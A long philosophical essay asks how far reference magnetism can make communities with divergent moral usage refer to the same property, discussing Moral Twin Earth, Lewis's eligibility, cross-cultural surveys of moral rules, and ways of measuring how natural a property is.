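# How much divergent moral usage reference magnetism can override

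## Moral words, reference magnets and the worry that a magnet is too strong

Reference magnetism is a thesis in metasemantics, the part of the philosophy of language that studies what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it is about. "London" refers to a city, for example, and "tiger" to a kind of animal. Most metasemantic theories explain reference by how speakers use a word, what they believe and what causes them to utter it. Reference magnetism adds that some properties are by their nature easier to refer to than others, and that a word can refer to such a property even when its speakers often misapply the word.

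Moral philosophers took up the idea because of a problem about disagreement. Moral realism is the view that moral sentences describe facts, some of which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. When two societies disagree about whether some punishment is "wrong", a realist wants to say that they are disagreeing about the same thing and cannot both be right. This requires their uses of the word to co-refer, meaning that they refer to the same property. But the societies apply the word to different acts, so it is not obvious why their uses should co-refer.

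### Twin Earth and Moral Twin Earth

Most work on this problem builds on a thought experiment about the word "water". In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours down to its English speakers, except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is not H2O but has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same in both places, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid. In 1750, however, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so an Earth speaker and a twin could have been exact duplicates in their feelings, thoughts and beliefs about the stuff they called "water". Putnam argues that the Earth speaker's word still referred to H2O and the twin's to XYZ, so what is in speakers' heads does not settle what their words refer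 to.

On Putnam's account, a relation between samples settles what "water" refers to. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" commits herself to counting a thing as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and as most of what her community calls "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take any amount of research. So an Earth speaker of 1750, handed a glass of XYZ, might well have called it "water" and would have been wrong, though no one alive could have corrected him. A community's use of a word can fail to match what the word refers to, and when it does, the speakers are mistaken. Moral realists would like to say the same about "good".

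Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, offered them a way to do so. Roughly, a word refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The mechanisms are ordinary: people have rough ways of recognising instances, pass on more or less correct beliefs, and defer to those who know more. The property then regulates the use of the word. In Boyd's example, "good" is regulated by a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperative work, control over one's own life and art, together with the attitudes and institutions that keep these goods supporting one another. The regulation can be loose. Boyd points out that nearly all biologists before Darwin attributed the adaptive features of plants and animals to God's planning, yet still learned an astonishing amount about those features.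 People could likewise hold a badly wrong theory of goodness and still be talking about goodness.

In papers of the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a second Twin Earth to show that this does not work for moral words. They stipulate that on Earth a consequentialist property, something like producing the most happiness, regulates the use of "good". On Moral Twin Earth a deontological property does so, one that includes duties, such as keeping promises, which hold even when breaking them would make people happier. Otherwise the word has the same normative role on both planets, meaning the part it plays in deciding what to do, blaming and criticising. People on both planets consult it when they decide what to do, usually let it override other considerations, and use it to criticise one another.

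Suppose somebody breaks a promise and makes people happier on the whole. An Earthling says that the act was good and a twin says that it was not. If Boyd is right, the two words refer to different properties, and both speakers may be telling the truth, just as both may be right when an Earthling says that a glass of H2O is full of "water" and a twin says that it is not. Most people accept this about water but resist it in the moral case, because the two speakers seem to disagree. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) tell a similar story in which humans and Martians meet, learn each other's languages and live alongside each other. They say that each group would surely translate the other's moral words into its own, and that the two groups would argue about morals.

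McPherson's *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* sets out the steps from this intuition to the rejection of Boyd's account. Real disagreement requires that the two speakers share a concept. For the realist, the referent of a moral concept doesn't shift with the speaker, as that of "now" does, so those who share the concept refer to the same property. Boyd's account implies that the Earthling and the twin refer to different properties, so on his account they share no concept and don't really disagree. But they plainly seem to disagree, so we must reject the account. Horgan and Timmons call this fault chauvinism, meaning that the theory ties the meaning of a word too closely to the way one group happens to use it.

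The same problem can arise between speakers on Earth. Horgan and Timmons quote a passage in which Putnam describes a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Putnam thought this badly wrong. If different properties regulated the two men's use of "impermissible", Boyd's account would imply that one of the better-known disputes in political philosophy was a misunderstanding about the word.

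"Water" and "good" differ in semantic stability, the degree to which a word keeps its referent when its use or surroundings change. If the liquid in the lakes were different, "water" would refer to something different. "Good" seems to keep its referent even when people apply it to very different things, provided that its normative role stays the same. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) illustrates the limits of this stability with a community whose members are disposed to call an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, and who say that regularly performing "obligatory" actions promotes fat loss and a longer life. These people are talking about exercise, and it would be odd to credit them with surprising moral opinions.

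Not everyone thinks that realists need a new theory of reference here. Elliott and Isserow themselves argue that disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and requires no shared meaning. If so, the Earthling and the twin can disagree whatever their words refer to. But this leaves open that both have spoken truly, which many realists cannot accept. In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) keeps causal regulation but has the regulating done by moral kinds, whose membership is settled by moral theory rather than natural science. McPherson worries that if moral enquiry is just what moral philosophers actually do, it could itself respond to different properties in different places.

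### Lewis on use and eligibility

Horgan and Timmons left the realist with an awkward choice. If an account of reference includes a community's whole moral outlook, it is chauvinistic. If it includes only what everyone who uses moral words would grant, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, or that right acts express equal concern and respect, it is far too thin, because many properties fit these platitudes equally well. The realist could use some factor besides usage to choose among those properties.

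David Lewis had described reference magnetism in two papers, from 1983 and 1984, while replying to a different argument of Putnam's. If the correct interpretation of a language is simply whichever one makes its speakers' total theory true, then any consistent theory has countless correct interpretations, including some on which every sentence is about numbers. Lewis answered that reference depends partly on what speakers do and partly on how eligible the referent is, and that more natural properties are more eligible. He wrote in the later paper that "the two desiderata trade off" (quoted in Schwarz 2006, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*), and he held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between them.

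A candidate is a property that a given word might refer to. Its fit with use is how well it makes true what a community says and accepts using the word. An elite property marks a real division in the world; Lewis calls such properties "natural", and other writers call them "joint-carving". A property's eligibility is how easy it is to refer to because of how elite it is, apart from anyone's usage. A reference magnet is a candidate much more eligible than its rivals. An override occurs when a word refers to a more eligible candidate even though another fits its use better.

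Schwarz illustrates the idea with two candidates for "tiger": the property of being a tiger and the property of being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance. Imagine villagers who often shout "tiger!" at far-off striped animals, some of which are nothing of the kind. The second property fits the shouts better. Yet the villagers are surely referring to tigers and sometimes getting it wrong, and a believer in magnets can say why: being a tiger is much the more elite property. (There is a rival explanation. The villagers would take the word back on a closer look, and taking a word back is also part of how they use it. How much is left for eligibility to explain depends on how fully one has described the use.)

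Schwarz argues that Lewis did not hold this view. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis thought that conventions about when to utter whole sentences fix what those sentences mean, and that naturalness plays a direct role only for sentences too long for anyone to use. Naturalness also helps fix the content of thoughts, for example by ruling out that a woman who orders mushroom soup really wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when no one is looking. Schwarz doubts that it is needed even there. So Lewis's authority supports the thesis less than people often assume, and the thesis has to be justified by what it can explain.

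Several philosophers have thought that reference magnetism can explain Moral Twin Earth. Mark van Roojen's version, as Tristram McPherson reports it, relies on the overlap between the consequentialist and the deontological property: most acts that have one have the other. If there is just one reference magnet near the two, both planets' moral words refer to it, and the Earthling and the twin disagree after all. Douglas Edwards has proposed adding eligibility to existing naturalist accounts of moral language for much the same purpose. Billy Dunaway and McPherson emphasize semantic stability. They think a realist should have a single theory of reference that explains why "good" is stable where "water" is not, and magnetism seems able to provide one. H2O and XYZ are presumably about equally elite, so speakers' surroundings can determine which one "water" refers to, whereas a moral property with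 no equally elite rival nearby would be the referent of "good" on both planets.

### Too weak or too strong

Each of these proposals relies on override, meaning that at least one community refers to a property that is not the best fit for its use of "good". If the magnet is the consequentialist property, Earth's usage already fits it and only the twins' usage is overridden. If the magnet is some third property, both planets have been misapplying "good", in different ways. Whether override occurs depends on two quantities. The usage gap is how much better the best-fitting candidate fits a community's use than the magnet does. The weight of eligibility is how much fit with use a given advantage in eligibility can outweigh.

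If the consequentialist property is the magnet and the weight is small, the twins' "good" still refers to the deontological property. The twins' gap is moderate, since their judgments differ from Earth's on matters such as broken promises but match on a great deal else, and a moderate gap is enough to defeat a weak magnet. People on the two planets therefore talk past each other, and the realist has the same problem she had on Boyd's account.

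If eliteness is given a large weight, the twins refer to what Earthlings refer to, as the realist hoped. But the thesis as stated doesn't limit this result to communities as similar to ours as theirs. A strong enough magnet would remain the referent for people who agree with Earth about only half the cases, and even for people who praise most of what Earth condemns. The exercise enthusiasts are the extreme case. Provided that no property to do with exercise is nearly as elite as the moral one, their "obligatory" will refer to moral obligation, and their remarks about the gym will express a mass of false moral beliefs. Horgan and Timmons complained that Boyd's account made reference depend too much on how a particular group uses a word, but with a magnet this strong, reference hardly depends on that use at all.

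Van Roojen's solution, in McPherson's summary, already contains a restriction, because the magnet has to lie in the vicinity of the properties that the two communities' usage picks out. The twins' property is near enough, and the exercisers' hopefully is not. But the restriction sets no definite limit until someone specifies how near the magnet has to be.

An objection that McPherson takes from James Dreier suggests that distance between properties may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the twins have two words. One has the normative role of our "good" but is causally sensitive to a different property. The other applies to exactly the things that our "good" applies to, but the twins never use it to deliberate or to criticise. Arguably the first is the better translation of "good", yet a theory based only on eligibility and on what speakers apply their words to would favour the second.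 If normative role helps determine which words a magnet can capture, that might explain why the exercisers escape and the twins do not. But normative role would not be enough by itself because, as McPherson observes, a shared role in deliberation and criticism seems sufficient to make people feel that two speakers disagree, but not to fix a unique property for them to disagree about.

A defender of magnets therefore needs to say how much divergent usage a magnet can override, and why. The limit should let us tell, from a description of a community's usage and of the candidate referents, whether a word refers to the magnet or to the candidate that best fits the usage. The reason for the limit has to be independent of the verdicts it is meant to support. Setting the weight of eligibility high for the twins and low for the exercisers only restates two intuitions without explaining them.

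## Describing how a community uses its moral words

Measuring the usage gap for a word like "wrong" requires a description of how people use it. Philosophers who discuss Moral Twin Earth usually mention only which acts people apply the word to and what part it plays in their decisions, but a description could include much more. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, treat interpretation as a function from facts about how somebody uses a term to what the term means. The facts they list as ones that might matter include the speaker's most resilient habits of inference and recognition, any rule she has laid down for the term, and her relations to her own past usage, her community and her physical surroundings.

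### Five parts of use

A community's use of a moral word has five parts worth distinguishing. The most obvious is how people apply the word to particular acts. These verdicts are easy to record and to misread, because they depend on what the speaker thinks happened. Two villages may disagree about whether drowning a certain woman was wrong only because one of them believes she had been poisoning the well.

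People also accept general principles, such as that one ought to keep promises. Some principles are modal, meaning they concern what would be true in other circumstances. For example, a person may insist that torture for fun would be wrong even in a country where everyone enjoyed watching it. On Frank Jackson's theory, which Eklund discusses in *Alternative Normative Concepts* (2012), principles alone determine what moral words refer to. One gathers a community's widely held and firmly entrenched moral beliefs, replaces the moral words with variables, and looks for the properties that make the result true.

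The third part is the inferences people draw between the word and other words, such as from "cruel" to "wrong" or from "wrong" to "deserves blame". The fourth is the word's normative role. The last is people's readiness to correct themselves. Like the villagers who shout "tiger!", people take back moral words, for instance when they learn a new fact or notice that they have treated similar cases differently.

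Jackson allows for self-correction by appealing to a "mature" version of a community's moral outlook. Eklund points out that the mature outlook needs to be the present one with its incoherences removed, because the theory would be trivial if it were whichever outlook gets the moral facts right. Anyone recording self-correction should likewise describe the evidence that leads people to withdraw the word "wrong". Recording that they are getting closer to the truth about wrongness would assume what the word refers to.

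### The Honor Code community

Golub's *Normative reference as a normative question* borrows a case from J. Robert G. Williams that shows how much the choice of description matters. The Honor Code community builds its morality around preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its moral judgments diverge radically from ours, but its moral words have the same normative role as ours.

Two properties are candidates for what the community's word "wrong" refers to. One is the property of damaging honour or spreading impurity, which we can call the honour property. The other is whatever property really makes up wrongness. Golub assumes for the sake of argument that Kant was right about this, so an act is wrong if it violates the categorical imperative, roughly the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Out of a hundred acts on which the community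 has a settled opinion, the honour property might match its verdicts on 95 and the Kantian property on 40. If we describe the community's usage only by which acts it calls wrong, the usage gap is 55 points, and only a very strong magnet could override it.

Golub's description of the case leaves open nearly all the other parts of use, which can shrink this gap or leave most of it in place. Suppose these people think it would be wrong to betray a friend even if nobody found out. Honour among them depends on reputation, so a secret betrayal would not reduce a person's honour, and their principle is false if "wrong" refers to the honour property. They infer "wrong" from "cruel" even when the victim is an outcast whom one can mistreat without disgrace. They say it is wrong to eat with certain families because they believe contact with those families makes children ill, and they stop saying it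 when a doctor shows them otherwise. Call these people the revisers.

Another community, the diehards, could apply "wrong" to exactly the same acts and do none of this. They hold that letting an insult pass would be wrong even if revenge ruined everybody. They infer "wrong" from "disgraceful" and hardly ever from "cruel". When they learn that the shunned families are healthy, they keep shunning them and say that illness was never the reason.

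The made-up scores below show how well each property fits each part of the two communities' use of moral words, out of 100. Each part has equal weight.

| Part of use | Revisers: honour property | Revisers: Kantian property | Diehards: honour property | Diehards: Kantian property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 95 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Principles | 60 | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| Inferences | 60 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
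| Normative role | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Self-correction | 45 | 75 | 90 | 35 |
| Average | 64 | 74 | 81 | 55 |

The Kantian property now fits the revisers' usage best, so their word could refer to it without any override. For the diehards, the gap falls from 55 points to 26, though it would fall only to 40 without the row for normative role. Equal weights are arbitrary, and someone who trusts firm principles over quick verdicts would get different totals. Still, when a philosopher reports that a magnet has overridden a community's usage, it is worth checking how much of that usage the report included.

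Boyd considered a historical objection about the sixteenth century, when many people believed in the divine right of kings. The well-being of kings and aristocrats, not human well-being in general, seems to have regulated their talk of "rights". Boyd replied that at bottom human well-being did regulate it. Eklund calls this "perhaps reasonable" speculation about the facts, but adds that it gives no reason to think that a community like the one the objection describes is impossible.

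Boyd thought that linguists from another planet, with no moral commitments, could in principle work out what human moral words refer to by looking for the property that best explains what a community's moral talk has achieved. Golub replies that nobody can say what it has achieved in practice without judging which goals are worth pursuing. This is a good objection to Boyd's method, but a weaker one to the kind of description set out here. Without taking a moral position, the visitors could record all five parts of the description and compare them with any candidate property specified in non-moral terms, although they could not tell which candidate was wrongness.

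Speakers' intentions might also belong on the list. David Brink holds that anyone who uses "right" intends to pick out whatever makes actions justifiable to other people. If the Honor Code people have this intention, they are talking about rightness however bad their judgments are. Golub asks what gives their intention this content, since they might mean something quite different from us when they speak of "justifying" an act to somebody. The answer has to come from other facts about them, so an appeal to intentions postpones the question. Golub thinks the answer is normative role.

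### What normative role settles

Some philosophers treat a word's role only as a test it must pass to count as moral, and let something else determine which property it refers to. A follower of Boyd could then say that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings share moral concepts even though their words refer to different properties. As Golub observes, this gains the realist little, since both groups may still be speaking the truth.

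Referential normativity, which Eklund formulated in a 2017 book, is the thesis that any two words with the same normative role thereby have the same referent. If the thesis is right, the revisers and the diehards both refer to what we refer to, and we don't need reference magnetism to explain why.

The case for the thesis is that it would rule out an uncomfortable situation. Eklund imagines a community whose "ought" has the same role as ours but applies to different acts. Suppose that our word fits a deontological theory and theirs a consequentialist one, and that they are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to. They agree that this is true in our sense of the word, but reply that in their sense they ought to, which is also true. We feel that they have missed something, but we can only say what it is in our own moral words, so the answer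 will trivially favour us. Either there is a further question that no one can express, or there is nothing more to settle and moral questions matter less than we thought. A realist can avoid this choice by denying that two words could share a role but differ in reference. Eklund takes no side on whether that denial is true.

Schroeter and Schroeter argue that the thesis is false, mainly because a word's role contains too little information to determine which property the word stands for. The role consists of the word's links with motivation, emotion and action, yet the thesis requires it to pick out one specific property, distinct even from properties that differ from it only in remote possible circumstances. The role is also compatible with the word merely expressing an attitude, standing for different properties in different contexts, or standing for a property that nothing has.

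They also set two conditions on any account of what words mean. The meanings it assigns must help explain how people reason and act, and must give a standard by which some of their beliefs can be false. Their example is Theresa May, the British prime minister who failed to get her Brexit plan through Parliament. Interpreting her word "Brexit" as referring to the number three would not help explain what she did, because the number has no connection with how she applied the word or reasoned with it. Referential normativity risks the same problem, because it assigns a referent to "wrong" while ignoring which acts people call wrong, and those verdicts are much of what one would want the referent to explain. Eklund has suggested that moral words may have their own reference relation. Schroeter and Schroeter answer that one would still have to explain why such words refer to anything.

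Golub keeps the thesis but stops looking for a property in the facts about use. On Golub's view, the Honor Code people's concept is the same as ours because it plays the same role, and we use moral theory to work out what it refers to, just as we use it to work out what is wrong. The view includes a version of expressivism on which moral claims express both ordinary beliefs and attitudes such as approval or plans. This avoids the complaint about thin inputs, but realists who appealed to reference magnetism to explain reference by how the world is divided up will probably not want it.

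Williams's position lies between these. On Golub's account, the right interpretation of people is the one on which they respond best to the reasons they have. The Honor Code people blame one another for acts they call "wrong", which is evidence that they mean wrongness. They are also very bad at identifying wrong acts, which is evidence against that reading, though other evidence may outweigh it. Golub thinks the mistakes should not count at all.

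Treating role as one part of use among others raises its own difficulty, because a property can make people's statements true but not their words' role. The score for role in the table above therefore needs interpreting. One could express the role as principles, such as "people have strong reason not to do what is wrong", and ask which candidate makes them true. Or one could follow Williams and ask which candidate would make it sensible to blame people as the community does. Either way, the Kantian property scores well only if violating the categorical imperative is a good reason for blame, which is a moral judgment. It is less risky to use role to decide whether a word is moral, and then count only the principles that people actually accept. For the diehards, this makes the gap 40 points instead of 26.

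### Three ways for communities to differ

The twins and the Honor Code people apply their moral words differently from us. Other communities use words that differ from ours in role, as with the exercise enthusiasts and Dreier's case of a word that matches our "good" only in application. Reference magnetism is meant to handle differences in application. When a word's role differs, we first have to ask whether it is a moral word, and so whether magnetism applies to it at all.

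Communities can also differ in how their moral words relate to one another. English speakers can say that an act was wrong but that nobody was to blame, and can ask whether they really ought to do what they morally ought to do. A language could have a single word for "wrong", "blameworthy" and "disgraceful", so that neither the statement nor the question could be translated into it. If somebody asked what its speakers' word for "wrong" referred to, we might have to answer that they have no such word, only one that has some of the same uses.

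### How far real societies share moral rules

Unlike philosophers, who invent their communities, anthropologists have evidence about actual ones. The largest hand-coded survey of this evidence is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse 2019). It tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess.

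The researchers used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of records, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The team gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, and two of the researchers judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, reviewed the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements. This produced 962 observations, and the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs recorded that they approved of respecting property. Approval of respect for property was recorded in 90% of the societies, of helping family in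 78%, of helping the group in 73%, of reciprocity in 72%, of deference in 58%, of bravery in 53% and of fair division in only 15%. Some of the absences must be due to thin records, since the team found more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it looks, because coders had to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. They were also coding ethnographers' prose, so the survey is evidence about the principles people accept, and only indirectly about how they use moral words.

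Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program to extend the survey to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of about 3,000 words and phrases associated with keeping or breaking the seven rules, and the program counted them in 9,653 paragraphs. Most societies showed signs of most of the rules, with small differences between regions. The program over-reported, however. Among paragraphs that people had already coded, it flagged 579 for family values, while the human coders had found 138. They argue that the errors are about equally common in the old and new societies, so the true rates should be similar too. This makes the earlier pattern more credible, but it adds no evidence about approval, because word counts give "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score.

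Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found more cases of admired theft: Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses. They also found that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting. They attribute such cases to competition between the seven values, with courage, for example, outranking property.

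The main objection to reading the surveys as evidence of a small usage gap is that people can share a general rule and apply it in opposite ways. Curry and colleagues found that nearly every society respected property, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. Where slaves count as property, "respect other people's property" requires returning a runaway, but an abolitionist can accept the same rule and hide him. The coding also recorded only whether a rule was present, not how people ranked it against other rules. Curry and colleagues had the impression that the ranking varied, with some societies putting family before group and others group before family.

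Two comments published with the study develop this point. The philosopher David Wong cites Confucius, who said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, and the later Confucian Xunzi, who said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. Both players favoured fairness, but the one who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares.

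Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to applications in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, which concern how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation. They could explain the differences between societies by how each ranks concerns such as care and liberty against others such as purity. Societies with a more individualistic morality were generally more permissive, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences for others. This is limited evidence about moral verdicts because manners differ from morals, but the results are what we would expect if verdicts differ because people weigh shared concerns differently.

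None of this shows that a real Honor Code community exists. Purity is not among the cooperation theory's seven rules, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that in a study of 3,902 people from 19 nations, purity was the moral concern most strongly related to cultural variation. But in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, people cooperated somewhat more in societies where they perceived stronger honour norms. Actual honour cultures therefore don't seem to have replaced ordinary cooperative morality with honour.

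### Whether every language has words for "right" and "wrong"

The evidence on vocabulary favours "good" and "bad". A team led by the psychologist Gerard Saucier looked for concepts shared by twelve very different languages, including Afar, from the Horn of Africa, and Wik-Mungkan, from Australia. According to *HBR daily stat morality and competence (2014)*, all twelve had words that translate as "good", "bad", "disobedient" and "ashamed". But twelve languages is a small sample, and a word that translates as "good" may also apply to food and weather.

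The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent decades looking for meanings that every language can express. In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* she lists 65, including good and bad but not right and wrong. Her work on the history of English suggests why, since "right" originally meant "straight". In *Right and wrong from philosophy to everyday discourse* she explores the hypothesis that English speakers increasingly used "right" and "wrong" as a pair of opposites over the centuries. In an article summarised on the website NSM Approach, she argues that scientists who credit all humans with a "universal sense of right and wrong" are looking at human morality through the English language.

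If Wierzbicka is correct, some real communities differ from English speakers in how their moral words are related, whatever they think about particular acts. They still have moral views, since they can condemn a murder as something very bad that no one should do. But their languages may have no single word for a magnet for "wrong" to attract, and "good" and "bad" would be better words for comparing them with English speakers.

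## Rating how eligible each candidate property is

The diehards' use of "wrong" fits the honour property far better than the Kantian one. Their word could still refer to the Kantian property, but only if that property is much more elite. To find out whether it is, we need a way of rating properties that doesn't depend on how the diehards, or anyone else, use the word.

### Lewis's measure

Lewis thought that a few properties are perfectly elite and that fundamental physics is the best guide to which they are. Every other property is less elite the longer its shortest definition in terms of those few. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) specifies that the definitions are written in a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly elite properties and whose other words are logical ones, such as "and", "not" and "every". A definition must be correct in every possible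 case, not just the actual ones. As a toy measure of length, Williams suggests counting the connectives, with a lower score meaning a more elite property. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly elite, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores 1.

Lewis needs to compare whole interpretations of a language, because the referent of one word affects which sentences are true and so which referents suit the other words. Williams therefore proposes that an interpretation's eligibility is the sum of the scores of everything it assigns to the words.

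On Williams's reading, Lewis had a reason to care about length that has nothing to do with ethics. In 1975 Lewis already held that the right account of what a community's words mean is the best theory of how the community uses its sentences, and simplicity is part of what makes a theory good. But anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing vocabulary. If "F" means "is such that the whole of physics is true", all of physics can be stated as "something is F". Lewis later blocked this by comparing theories only as stated in the austere language. An interpretation that assigns elite properties to words is short in that language, so its eligibility is just its simplicity. If Williams is right, magnetism follows from how we judge theories in general, and a moral realist who appeals to it is not inventing a rule to save morality.

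### A simplified case

Take two crude candidates for "wrong", hurting somebody and breaking a promise. Defining either in the austere language would require describing it in terms of particles. Suppose that somebody gets hurt in exactly a million arrangements of particles, and that describing each arrangement takes 1,000 predicates joined by "and". The definition lists these descriptions with "or" between them, so it contains a billion predicates and one fewer connective. Suppose also that somebody breaks a promise in 1.1 million arrangements. A third candidate is hurting somebody in any way except one freakish arrangement that has never occurred and never will.

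| Candidate for "wrong" | Arrangements in the definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hurting somebody | 1,000,000 | 999,999,999 |
| Breaking a promise | 1,100,000 | 1,099,999,999 |
| Hurting somebody, with one freakish exception | 999,999 | 999,998,999 |

The third candidate has the best score because leaving an item off a list makes the list shorter. But it is the kind of gerrymandered property that should be less elite than plain hurting. The other two scores differ by only about a tenth, a smaller gap than we would expect if one of those properties were a reference magnet.

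A defender of Lewis could reply that a list is not the shortest definition. If a compact formula covered all million arrangements, the definition of the gerrymandered property would need an exception at the end ("and not in this way"). That would add another 1,001 connectives, and the property would rightly score worse than hurting. But nobody has such a formula. Williams admits to having no clue how to define even shoes or string in terms of microphysics, and wrongness is surely harder. The real lists may also be infinite, since they have to cover every possible arrangement, in which case there are no totals to compare.

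The difficulty also arises for non-moral words. John Hawthorne raised it in 2006 and again in *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007). As Dunaway and McPherson present the objection, Lewis's measure cannot distinguish between the ordinary large-scale candidates for a word. The property of being a rabbit has an extremely long definition in terms of particles, and so does the property of being either a rabbit or a newborn hare. If eligibility can't distinguish between such candidates, use alone has to determine which one the word refers to. Reference is then indeterminate when several candidates fit the use equally well, and it shifts when use changes slightly, because some other candidate of about the same eliteness will fit the new use better.

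Hawthorne's objection is about large-scale words in general. Dunaway and McPherson apply it to "ought", where shifts in reference do the most harm to realism. If people stop thinking it wrong to work on Sundays, a realist wants to say that they have changed their minds about wrongness. Reference magnetism was supposed to prevent shifts in reference, but on Lewis's measure "wrong" may have begun to refer to a slightly different property, about as elite as the old one, so that people were right both before and after.

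### An interpretation on which everyone is talking about numbers

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, found the opposite problem, in which eligibility does settle what words refer to but assigns them the wrong referents. On one of the strange interpretations in Putnam's argument, "London" refers to Sydney, and what other words refer to changes as well, so that every sentence keeps its truth value. Lewis's answer assumes that such interpretations take longer to define than sensible ones, but Williams shows that some may have shorter definitions.

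Logicians can reinterpret any consistent collection of sentences as truths about whole numbers. Roughly, they go through the sentences of the language in a fixed order, decide whether to count each one as true, and let numbers stand in for the things the sentences mention. Each predicate then applies to a definable set of numbers. The length of its definition depends on how long it takes to specify the original sentences, not on how complicated rabbits or people are. The arithmetic adds little length, provided that the austere language contains enough logic or set theory. So if the world is complex enough and the language simple enough, the numerical interpretation is shorter than the ordinary one. It also fits use perfectly, because it makes everything that people accept true.

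In the simplified case, suppose that this recipe assigns "wrong" a set of numbers definable with 50,000 connectives. That score is about 20,000 times better than the score for hurting somebody. If the other words score as well, somebody who says that it is wrong to betray a friend is determinately stating a fact of arithmetic.

One way to avoid Williams's result is to deny that fitting use is only a matter of making the right sentences true. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that Lewis did deny this. On his reading, Lewis holds that we should first interpret people as having beliefs that are reasonable given their evidence, and that what they mean by their words follows from what they believe. Nobody could reasonably interpret a woman staring at a rabbit as forming a belief about whole numbers. But on this reading eliteness affects what words mean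 only indirectly, by helping to determine which beliefs are reasonable, and it may no longer be the kind of eliteness measured by distance from physics.

### One ranking for several jobs

Lewis used eliteness to explain much besides reference. On his account, two things are perfect duplicates if they share their perfectly elite properties. The laws of nature are the generalisations that best combine strength with simplicity in the austere language. Every truth about the world depends on how the perfectly elite properties are distributed. Eliteness also explains why it is reasonable to generalise from past cases about some properties but not others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, think that philosophers waste their time announcing whether they "accept" the distinction between elite properties and the rest, and should instead ask how many of these roles a single ranking of properties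 can fill. They side with neither the enthusiasts nor the sceptics, but their question matters to moral realists because a ranking that is right for stating laws of nature may be wrong for a theory of reference.

Weatherson thinks that no single ranking of properties serves every purpose. We readily generalise about colours, although they play no central role in the laws of nature and make for little objective similarity. Being an electron is highly elite, but somebody who didn't already know this would not be justified in drawing conclusions about all electrons from one. For meaning, Lewis needs the kind of eliteness that bears on which generalisations are reasonable, as Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows. In Weatherson's version, grue things differ from green things only among objects that the speaker and her audience could never have come across. Somebody who has seen a great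 many green emeralds has therefore seen just as many grue ones, but her evidence supports the belief that all emeralds are green and not the belief that all emeralds are grue. This difference in what she can reasonably infer explains why her word "green" means green.

Epistemic eliteness gives the realist some help. A child who hears people condemn one cruel act after another may reasonably conclude that cruelty is wrong, but it would be crazy to conclude that only cruelty with one freakish exception is wrong. This rules out the gerrymandered candidate without anyone having to count connectives. But it's hard to see how the same test could put the Kantian property far above the honour property. A child among the diehards generalises about disgrace as easily as our children do about cruelty, and on equally good evidence. Epistemic eliteness separates the sane candidates from the crazy ones,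 but a reference magnet must also be more eligible than the other sane candidates.

### Large-scale properties that are elite in their own right

Other repairs drop the assumption that a property's eliteness depends on its distance from physics. One of them, which Hawthorne called "emergentism", holds that some large-scale properties are more elite than their definitions in terms of particles would suggest. Williams examines a similar view, on which perfectly elite properties exist wherever there are laws, causes and objective resemblances, including in geology and biology as well as physics. On this view, being a rabbit could be elite in its own right.

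Williams points out that this has metaphysical drawbacks. Followers of Lewis usually expect perfectly elite properties to vary independently, but presumably nothing could match a rabbit particle for particle and fail to be a rabbit. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, so vagueness would belong to the world itself and not merely to our descriptions of it. It is also unclear whether someone with the vocabulary of every science could define "thick" ethical concepts, which both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty or courage.

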